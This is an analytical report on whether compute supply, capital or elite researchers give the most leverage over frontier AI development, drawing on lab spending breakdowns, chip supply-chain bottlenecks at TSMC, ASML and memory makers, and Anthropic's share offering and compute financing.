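# Compute, Capital or Talent: What Gives Leverage over AI Development

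## How compute, money and researchers combine, and what leverage means

Leverage over AI development is the power to change how fast AI advances, who gets ahead, or the kinds of AI that companies build. People who work on AI policy disagree about who holds most of it. Some point to the firms and governments that supply computing power, others to the investors and technology companies that supply money, and others to a small pool of researchers with rare skills. This matters because a government that wants to slow AI down or steer it must choose whether to act on chips, finance or people.

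The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general ability at a given date, and the frontier labs that train them. The best-known labs are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. Compute is the computing power that trains, tests and runs models. Engineers usually count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Capital is the money that pays for chips, data centres and staff, whether it comes from profits, investors or lenders. Elite researchers are the few hundred to few thousand people able to lead or markedly improve the training of a frontier model. The range is wide because nobody keeps a register and the count depends on the cutoff chosen.

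### How a lab makes a frontier model

Work on a new model starts with researchers proposing changes, such as a different network design, a new mix of training text, or another way of rewarding correct answers. Nobody can reliably tell by inspection which ideas will work, so the lab trains small models with and without each change and compares them. It then tests the promising changes at larger sizes, because a gain in a small model sometimes disappears in a big one. Ted Moskovitz leads the Anthropic team that studies how to turn compute into better models. In an interview for Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, Moskovitz described experiments as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company commits compute to a big run. Moskovitz most valued the ability to tell what an experiment does and does not show, because too many things vary at once for clean comparisons.

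The large training run comes next. It starts with pre-training, in which a training program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers (parameters) to make it better at predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training then refines the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives reasoning training as the most relevant example, in which the lab uses worked examples and rewards for good answers to teach the model to think at length before it replies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, though adding compute to the initial training still helps. Once the lab releases the model, generating each answer, which engineers call inference, takes additional compute.

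A lab's compute therefore goes to three uses: experiments, final training runs and serving users. The final run takes a small part of the money, though it gets most of the public attention. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took the research and development (R&D) compute bills of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market filings. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each model needed, the speed of the chips, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the hourly rental price. Final runs made up 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. For OpenAI in 2024, the figure was 9.6 percent of roughly $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Three companies are a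 small sample and the error margins are wide, but final runs were a minority of the spending at all three, even though the companies differ greatly in size and business model.

Research compute is the part of compute that goes to experiments. An experiment needs both chips to run it and a researcher who can choose it well and interpret the result.

The uses of compute also compete with one another, because chips that are serving customers cannot run experiments. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest. Serving customers also brings in revenue, which, along with investment and debt, pays for more chips and staff.

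### Three senses of leverage

People often use "leverage" to mean three different things. The first is contribution, meaning how much AI progress would change with slightly more or less of an input. In a dry summer, an extra can of water helps a gardener's tomatoes more than an extra spoonful of fertiliser, so water has the higher contribution.

Scarcity is how hard and slow it is to get more of an input, and it raises the price. A plumber charges far more on Christmas Day than on an ordinary Tuesday for the same repair, because hardly any other plumbers will come.

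Control is the ability to change what gets built by withholding or redirecting an input. For example, a caretaker with the only key to a village hall may earn very little and have no part in the Christmas play, but can prevent the play by keeping the hall locked, or give its Saturday slot to the choir.

Investing heavily in a company does not always bring control over it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes a share structure in which the founders will jointly hold a single special share. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. A separate class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, has almost no votes. Some of the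 firms that have contributed a great deal of money to Anthropic therefore have little control over it, at least through voting. A partner that also supplies chips may have other ways to apply pressure.

### One lab's budget

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from figures in the news outlet The Information. Late that year, Anthropic projected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and the writing-down of assets. Adding the two gives total spending of $9.7 billion. Training models reportedly cost $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI treats as R&D compute. A gross margin of 40 percent implies that serving customers cost the other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Compute therefore cost $6.8 billion, about 70 percent of the total, and the remaining $2.9 billion went to staff and everything else. Epoch AI made the same breakdown for MiniMax and Z.ai from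 their published accounts.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Compute for R&D | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | in the line above | 27% | 15% |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, and the total is probably too low. Anthropic later disclosed in its prospectus an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, gives a net loss of $42 billion, which falls to about $8 billion without a $34 billion accounting charge. An operating loss includes some costs that Epoch AI's starting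 figure leaves out, so the gap does not directly measure extra spending on any one item.

The sums have since grown much larger. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That was somewhat less than three-fifths of its operating expenses for the quarter, which Nolan (2026) reports as $17.5 billion in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Most of the compute still goes into research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers.

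Compute's 70 percent share of the budget is some indication of its leverage. If a lab can buy as much as it wants at a fixed price, it will shift money around until the last dollar spent on chips brings as much benefit as the last dollar spent on staff. Spending is then a fair guide to contribution, because one percent more of an input the lab spends twice as much on should bring twice the benefit. Even then, the 70 percent overstates compute's contribution, because it includes compute that serves users, which earns money but doesn't directly improve the next model. R&D compute alone comes to $4.1 billion, against $2.9 billion for staff and other costs, which is a much closer ratio.

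The rule's conditions are also doubtful, because labs cannot always get the chips they want and there is no fixed price for a researcher whom several rivals are trying to hire. More importantly, the rule covers only small changes, while much of the argument about power concerns large ones, such as a cut-off in chip supply or a staff walkout.

The effect of a large change in one input depends on whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. Flour and yeast are complements in a bakery, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. A baker spends very little on yeast but can't make an ordinary loaf without it. Butter and margarine are substitutes, because a baker can use one in place of the other. Chips and researchers can be complements in an AI lab. Suppose a lab's chips can run 100 experiments a month, but its researchers can design and interpret only 60. More chips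 would add nothing. In a second lab with the same spending on each, the researchers have 100 good experiments ready but the chips can run only 60, so more researchers would add nothing. An outsider who saw only the two budgets couldn't tell which lab needed chips and which needed researchers. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another, and researchers dispute its value for AI research.

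Even an essential input gives its supplier leverage, in the sense of control, only if the buyer would struggle to replace that supplier. Bakers need yeast, but a yeast seller can't dictate terms to a baker who can buy the same yeast next door.

The price of compute is evidence of how scarce it is. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which, as Nolan reports, "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. The Chinese business site TMTPost, in *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), puts the short-term spending at $5 billion, about half the quarter's compute bill. A company that pays a premium for that much compute is short of it now. But Anthropic expects to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, so the premium is good evidence of scarcity over months and weaker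 evidence of scarcity over years. Researchers' pay is a similar test for talent.

### Pace, lead and direction

An input may also have leverage over the pace of AI as a whole, which company or country leads, or what the labs build, without having leverage over all three. If a gifted researcher takes a valuable method to another lab, the two labs may swap places while the frontier advances at much the same speed. If every lab had to wait an extra year for new chips, progress at the frontier might slow while the labs' ranking stayed the same.

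Export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, are meant mainly to affect one country's lead over another. Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said in a late 2025 interview for ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that leading in compute gives the United States time but does not by itself ensure safety. A country still has to decide how to use that time.

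Companies often make decisions about direction internally, without needing new resources. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how labs divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of its R&D compute and research driven by AI systems themselves took about 12 percent, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week at one company is thin evidence about labs in general. But whoever sets those percentages could double the share for safety without buying a chip or hiring anyone, and chip makers and investors might not notice.

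### From the AI triad to the three positions

Buchanan also gave the question much of its present form in a 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He summed up modern AI in a sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called computing power, algorithms and data the AI triad, and illustrated them with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of text. They designed an algorithm with about 175 billion parameters to predict the next word, and ran it on powerful computers for days.

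At the time, policymakers talked mostly about data and algorithms. Commentators endlessly compared data to oil, as a CSET essay on the triad complained, while compute was seen as a boring commodity. According to *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), Buchanan thought data was overvalued as a choke point and compute was the better lever, because advanced chips are made in only a few places and governments can license their export. Gupta and Reddie object that officials in Washington went from treating compute as a bottleneck for frontier research to treating it as a measure of danger, largely because chips are easy to count and inspect. They are criticizing weapons policy, but their warning also applies to AI development, where the ease of controlling an input is no evidence that it contributes most. Barnett (2025) names two routes to a more capable model, more compute and more efficient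 algorithms, and export controls on chips directly restrict only the first. The second, algorithmic progress, consists of improvements in method that reach the same ability with less compute.

To work out who has power over AI development, we need to know who supplies each part of the triad. Algorithms come from researchers. Compute comes from a long chip supply chain, and somebody has to pay for it. Data has no single supplier of comparable importance. Labs gather text from the web, license it, pay experts to write and grade examples, or generate it with their existing models, and then skilled staff decide what to keep. A lab with money and skilled staff can therefore get most of the data it needs. The main exception is the record of how people use a popular product, which a rival can't just buy, though a company gets that record by first building something people want to use. If we treat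 data as a result of the other inputs and add money, the candidates are compute, capital and talent.

Those who favour compute argue that money and ideas achieve little without advanced chips, so the few who can supply or withhold chips set the limits for everyone else. Those who favour capital reply that money can buy chips and hire researchers. Epoch AI observes that recent growth in compute can continue only with exponentially more money, so on this view power belongs to whoever can raise that money or refuse to provide it. Those who favour talent answer that rich rivals can buy the same chips, and that a small group of people who know what to do with them, and are free to leave, makes the difference.

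## The case that compute supply decides

People who think compute decides who has leverage over AI development start from scaling laws. These describe how a model's errors in predicting the next word fall along a smooth curve as researchers train the same kind of model with more compute, enlarging the model and its training text to match. The curve is usually a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the error by the same proportion. Suppose the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11 percent cut. Each further 11 percent cut takes another tenfold increase, so two cuts take a hundred times the original compute. A lab can use the curve to forecast how much a bigger run will reduce the error before paying for it.

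Labs have kept paying for more compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010, a rate that gives a thousandfold increase in five years. The paper also draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the AI pioneer Rich Sutton observed that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This brought quick gains, but breakthroughs more often came from simple methods that could make use of more compute.

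The argument that whoever has the most compute leads also assumes that rival labs will have roughly the same methods. Those who favour compute have a decent reason to expect this. Any number of labs can use a published idea at once, and copying it costs almost nothing, so methods spread over time. Chips don't spread this way, because a chip that is running one lab's experiment can't run another's. Sastry and colleagues point out that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3 either had plenty of compute or had large grants from organisations that did.

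That history is only suggestive, because organisations rich enough to own so many chips could also afford good engineers. The curves don't settle the matter either, because they hold the method fixed, while real labs use different methods and a better network design makes the curve steeper. Prediction error is also an unreliable guide to how well a model will do a particular task.

### Four properties that make compute controllable

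Even if chips and know-how contributed equally to progress, chips might still give more control over AI development. Sastry and colleagues compare compute with data, algorithms and talent on four properties: whether outsiders can detect it, whether its holder can deny it to others, whether anyone can count it, and how few firms supply it.

Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Amazon's cloud business announced one with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A box of eight draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs permits and a heavy power supply, and it usually shows up on satellite images. Private companies can check on these sites, as governments can. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has sent its own teams to check building progress and power supply at American data centres, according to 张's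 account of its October 2026 earnings call (*台积电法说会*, 2026). An inspector who finds a data centre still doesn't know what its chips are computing.

Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, for example by disconnecting it from the network. Many labs rent their chips from cloud companies, which can close an account. Sastry and colleagues contrast chips with RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. RSA is mathematics, so anyone who has read it can pass it on for free. Chips have to travel from a factory to a buyer, and a government can stop them on the way, as the US did with export controls on memory chips bound for China.

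Chips are also easy to count, and manufacturers publish their top speed. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that labs commonly use for training, so 20,000 of them can do at most about 5 × 10^25 operations in a month. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can therefore calculate the most computation it could use for training with them in a given period. There is no comparable unit for researchers. Citation counts vary by field and favour older people, and a head count gives the newest recruit the same weight as the person who found the key method.

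The last property is concentration. A government that wants to influence ten thousand chip buyers would rather deal with one or two sellers, and some steps of the chip supply chain have only one seller.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate talent low on ease of counting and medium on the rest. These ratings are judgements, and the authors concede that their focus on deep learning, the compute-intensive kind of AI behind current models, tilts the analysis towards compute. But the case for control depends on how few firms supply each step between raw silicon and a working data centre, and on how long a buyer would need to find a way around them, rather than on fine distinctions between "medium" and "high".

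### From the lithography machine to the power supply

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which lithography machines print circuits with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the EUV machines. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so buyers can't expect a second supplier soon. Chipmakers arrange purchases well ahead, and in October TSMC's finance chief described equipment supply as tight.

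TSMC uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. The research firm TrendForce put its share of the world market for contract chipmaking at 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026). *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能 魏哲家直言「台積電一片都不剩」* (何, 2026) gives TSMC 75 percent for the third quarter but doesn't name a source. All these figures include cheap chips for cars and appliances. In the advanced processes that AI chips need, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90 percent.

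New chip factories take a long time to start producing at volume. In October 2026 TSMC announced an extra plant in Tainan for its 3-nanometre process, one of its newest. It expects volume production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement. Other 3-nanometre plants in Tainan and Arizona should start during 2027. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting equipment from its older 5-nanometre process. Its total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

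The part of the chip that does the calculating, called logic, is useless unless data reaches it fast enough. The data comes from stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which three companies supply: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). All three makers had sold practically everything they could produce, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Makers can switch production from other kinds of memory, but one wafer of HBM takes up as much factory capacity as three wafers of ordinary server memory, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*.

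Packaging joins the logic and the memory. TSMC's CoWoS process places them side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon. TSMC has expanded this step much faster than it can build wafer factories. Its packaging capacity grew from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, according to the benchmarks Epoch AI uses. *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*, from the newsletter techsoda, cites a TrendForce projection of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026. The packaging firms SPIL and Amkor have taken some of the overflow, and Intel offers an alternative process.

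Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, relies on TSMC to make them. Sastry and colleagues estimated a few years ago that Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, but that figure left out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Nvidia's share of TSMC's chip packaging is a better guide to its position, because nearly all leading AI chips go through that step. Creative Strategies puts that share at about half of the 2026 output. Google develops its chips with Broadcom, and Amazon gets help from Marvell and Alchip. A company with a new design doesn't need its own factory, but it has to plan the product with TSMC years ahead and then wait for the same wafers as Nvidia.

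Finished chips go into data centres, which a handful of large cloud companies dominate. A big data centre costs billions of dollars and usually takes a year or more to build, and a new grid connection can take longer. No electricity supplier has a market share close to TSMC's, though a local utility may be the only one that can serve a given site. In a Stanford teaching calculator, power is the tightest constraint, growing by 15 percent a year while chip production grows by 45 percent. Those figures are default settings for a classroom exercise, but when TSMC's teams checked American sites in October, they found that cloud companies had prepared well. TSMC still expected demand for chips to exceed supply after allowing for power.

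### The tightest step

Making AI chips requires every step, so the scarcest one limits total output. By December 2026 the scarcest step was probably advanced wafer production, though it had not been a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. They could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phone and laptop chips. According to the market-research site DRAMeXchange, AI designers have since moved to the 3-nanometre process, which many phone and PC chips still depend on. There is also less phone business left to displace. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 21 percent from smartphones.

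On December 4, at the ground-breaking for TSMC's fifth factory in Arizona, chief executive C.C. Wei told customers that he had no more wafers to give them. He blamed the equipment makers in the audience, saying "they did not give us enough tools", as quoted by Edser (2026) in *'They did not give us enough tools'*. Wei named the executives of ASML and of two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and told customers to go and talk to them, according to 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026). He was joking, and he had every reason to blame someone else for the shortage, but the remark fits what TSMC had told investors about equipment in October.

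Memory is the other candidate for the main limit, since Epoch AI expected that shortage to continue well past December. But the heads of AMD and Broadcom were asking for more wafers, which would be odd if they had no memory to go with them. This suggests that wafers are the tighter limit, though the inference is loose because AMD also sells ordinary processors that need no HBM. Broadcom has also named optical parts and circuit boards as limits, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

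### How suppliers choose who gets chips

A seller with too many buyers would normally raise its price until some of them gave up. Chen (2026) reports in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that packaging firms and makers of older kinds of chips have raised their prices. According to Morales (2026) in *It will be a long time before we can meet customer demand*, however, TSMC's Wei told shareholders in June that prices would stay stable. TSMC's prices are still high enough to give it a gross margin of 66 percent. But if they are lower than the keenest buyers would pay, TSMC must use something other than price to choose between those buyers.

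Much of the choice about who gets chips is made long before delivery. TSMC plans its capacity with its customers and with their customers, who are mostly cloud companies. It looks at the cloud companies' spending plans, finances, building sites and power. TSMC says it does this to avoid building factories for demand that never arrives. This presumably also gives a buyer who can show a finished building and the money to fill it a stronger claim than one with only a plan.

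Large early commitments also help buyers secure supply. Creative Strategies estimates that Nvidia secured about 650,000 packaging wafers for 2026, and supply chain contacts told the firm that Nvidia was also taking most of each further increase in capacity. Every other designer of complex AI chips had to compete for the rest.

TSMC doesn't give everything to the largest buyer, though. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked for more wafers in a speech at the Arizona ceremony. Wei replied that Apple, AMD and Nvidia were all good friends, and asked what the others would do if one customer got everything. TSMC also has a commercial reason to divide its supply. If it gave Nvidia's rivals so little that they gave up, it would be left with one enormous customer able to bargain hard over price.

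Memory has been scarce even for favoured customers. Around the start of 2026, Micron said it could supply only half to two-thirds of key customers' expected demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*. Some buyers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines. Such buyers clearly have money, but they still have to wait for the lines to be built.

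Firms further down the supply chain make the same kind of choice. Nvidia decides which cloud companies and labs receive its chips first, and Google decides how many of its own chips to keep. Before a lab's order is filled, several other firms have already determined how many chips are available.

Building its own factory does not easily free a company from depending on TSMC. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing a partnership with it. Wei has said that various arrangements are possible but that TSMC must operate the plant. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites people in the supply chain who thought the October earnings call showed TSMC asserting its bargaining power increasingly openly.

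### What chip suppliers cannot decide

Compute suppliers have much more leverage over the pace of AI development and over who leads it than over its direction. If TSMC delivered only half the wafers needed for Google's chips, Google's next model might come later or be smaller, but TSMC would have no say in whether that model wrote software or designed drugs.

Those who favour compute reply that labs differ in what they want to build, so whoever decides which labs get chips also affects what gets built. Sastry and colleagues note that policymakers could direct compute towards projects they consider beneficial. A cloud company can also attach conditions to the chips it rents out, and Google is both a supplier and a lab. Suppliers do have this power, but chipmakers show little sign of using it. Wei told investors that TSMC wanted every opportunity it could get and had no intention of leaving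 business to others. A company with that policy is not choosing customers by the kind of AI they plan to make. Governments are more likely to use chip supply to influence what gets built, because they don't lose a sale each time they block one.

Withholding new chips is also slow to take effect. TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, so if it refused to make more, the customer would be affected only months later, and the chips already in data centres would keep working. A lab would fall behind gradually as its rivals added newer machines. A cloud company, by contrast, could stop a training run the same day by switching off the chips it rents out.

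Critics can also point to competition between chip designers. A lab that dislikes Nvidia's terms can buy from AMD or rent Google's or Amazon's chips, and Broadcom now designs chips for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This competition weakens Nvidia, and Broadcom's custom designs have made it one of TSMC's three largest customers within three years. Holders of the compute view reply that these rivals all order from TSMC. More competition between designers means more bidders for the same wafers, which if anything strengthens TSMC. Samsung and Intel could weaken TSMC by catching up, but both remain behind it at 3 nanometres.

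TSMC can't expand without ASML's machines, and neither company makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Several firms could each interrupt the supply of AI chips, but none could produce them alone. The claim that compute decides is therefore stronger for the supply chain as a whole than for any one company in it.

The hardest objection to answer is that shortages end. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but by techsoda's figures, TSMC's packaging shortfall was on course to shrink from about 20 percent of demand early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year. TSMC is building nearly 20 factories and expects to more than double its yearly output of 2-nanometre wafers, its most advanced, in 2027. Demand could also weaken. 何 reports that an index of American-listed chip shares fell 6.4 percent on worries that the AI boom was slowing.

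So far, though, each time one shortage has eased, another has taken over. Memory became the bottleneck in 2025 as packaging loosened, followed by wafers and the machines that print them. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports a more guarded remark by Wei, that customers keep raising their requests and nobody can tell whether the gap will widen or narrow. TSMC has an interest in telling investors that demand is strong, but it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026, which suggests it believes what it tells them.

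When a shortage moves from one step of production to another, compute stays scarce but a different firm profits. A supplier keeps its control longer if buyers have no alternative. If wafers, memory and machines all became plentiful next year, Micron would lose most of its hold over customers, who could buy from SK Hynix or Samsung instead. ASML would have a shorter order book, but it could still stop a chipmaker from expanding by refusing to sell it a machine.

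## The case that capital decides

Those who think capital decides argue that chips and people are both for sale, so whoever can put up tens of billions of dollars a year determines which companies stay at the frontier. They generalise from cases such as Nvidia, which secured much of TSMC's packaging capacity by committing money early. Similarly, a lab that wants a rival's researcher can make a better offer. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, writes that cash "often translates linearly to model quality" and calls access to capital a major moat.

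AI progress doesn't rise linearly with spending. Under the scaling laws, each equal cut in a model's error multiplies the compute it needs, so the second billion dollars buys less improvement than the first. But the case for capital requires only that a lab drops out if it can't pay for the next generation of models, however good its staff are. Anthropic's operating expenses came to $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and few organisations could cover that for long.

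### The largest spenders

By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items.

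Capital spending, money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips, is a better guide to a single year. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists 2026 plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion. The four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

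The Next Web reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in the world, into negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeds the cash their operations bring in. They have to cover the shortfall by drawing on savings, borrowing or selling shares. Lenders don't yet have much influence over them, because they could end the shortfall by building less, but a few years of spending at this rate would change that.

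The list of big spenders doesn't match the list of leading labs, which is also a problem for the capital view. Pejic counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the companies that have dominated frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon rely heavily on other companies' models, and Pejic judges that Meta's Llama lacks influence in the market. Amazon and Microsoft could argue that they invest in AI by renting data centres to the labs, but Meta's position is harder to explain, because it has spent on the scale of the leaders without joining them. This suggests that money is necessary for a place at the frontier but doesn't guarantee one.

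### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic, unlike Google, has no older business to fund it. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026. On November 17, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described a planned offering of 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the midpoint. The next day Anthropic (2026) priced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares.

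The sale closed on November 20 and raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Seven suppliers (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of TSMC) bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in a private sale, bringing Anthropic's total to about $117.6 billion before fees. The share price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so Anthropic gave up roughly 8 percent of its ownership.

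The company has promised to spend far more. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. The leases last between one and 20 years, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which also reports another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. The November money would cover a little over a quarter of the leases, or about a fifth of the combined total. Customers, lenders and future shareholders will have to provide the rest.

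Some of these promises are much firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as each company delivers that capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Anthropic's deals with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, are worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods end in January and March 2027.

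Contracts that reserve years of chip capacity are good evidence for the capital view. A supplier will sign one only with a customer it expects to be able to pay, so a lab that investors trust can reserve chips before they are made. A rival with equally good researchers but a weaker balance sheet can't offer the same assurance of payment.

### Landlord, lender and shareholder

Some of the companies Anthropic pays for compute also lend it money and own part of it. Its arrangement with Broadcom shows how this happens.

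Anthropic wants to rely less on cloud companies that compete with it, so it has started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the sites and power and run the data centres for it. The chips are TPUs, which Google designs with Broadcom. Anthropic leases them from Broadcom under a five-year agreement with payments of $125.2 billion before interest.

Someone has to pay for the hardware before it earns any rent. Broadcom's *Landmark $63 Billion Financing* (2026) describes one arrangement, in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company set up to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom makes a sale, but it has also promised to support the equipment's later value, up to the amount of the loans that have first claim on it. If AI chips lose value faster than the banks expect, Broadcom bears part of the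 loss.

Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of its rent with notes, which are promises to pay later, and this makes Broadcom its lender. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic can never draw this money as cash. The notes carry 9 percent annual interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for three years, it would owe about $1.31 billion at the normal rate and about $1.47 billion at the higher one.

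Finally, the notes can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom was among the suppliers that bought shares in November. Google and Amazon have the same three roles but acquired them differently, having invested in Anthropic since 2023 and 2024.

| | Compute Anthropic rents | Credit and further funding | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Up to $20 billion, subject to revenue targets and other conditions | About $10 billion bought under a March 2026 agreement, and more in November |
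| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans, and up to $15 billion more as capacity milestones are met | About $5 billion bought under an April 2026 agreement |
| Broadcom | Equipment under the $125.2 billion lease programme | Up to $42 billion in notes that pay rent | Bought in November, with more if notes convert |

Google's $20 billion may now be smaller, because the agreement reduces it by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside the public offering.

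Companies that lease compute to AI labs can influence them through prices, delivery dates and the choice of hardware. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's decisions on pricing and hardware could affect Anthropic's access to compute, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Forlini reports a similar warning about the cloud companies, which need chips for their own AI products and could serve themselves first. They may also learn about Anthropic's plans from what it orders. SpaceXAI's right to cancel is a more direct threat. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the compute has been delivered, and a lab would struggle to replace that much compute in 90 days.

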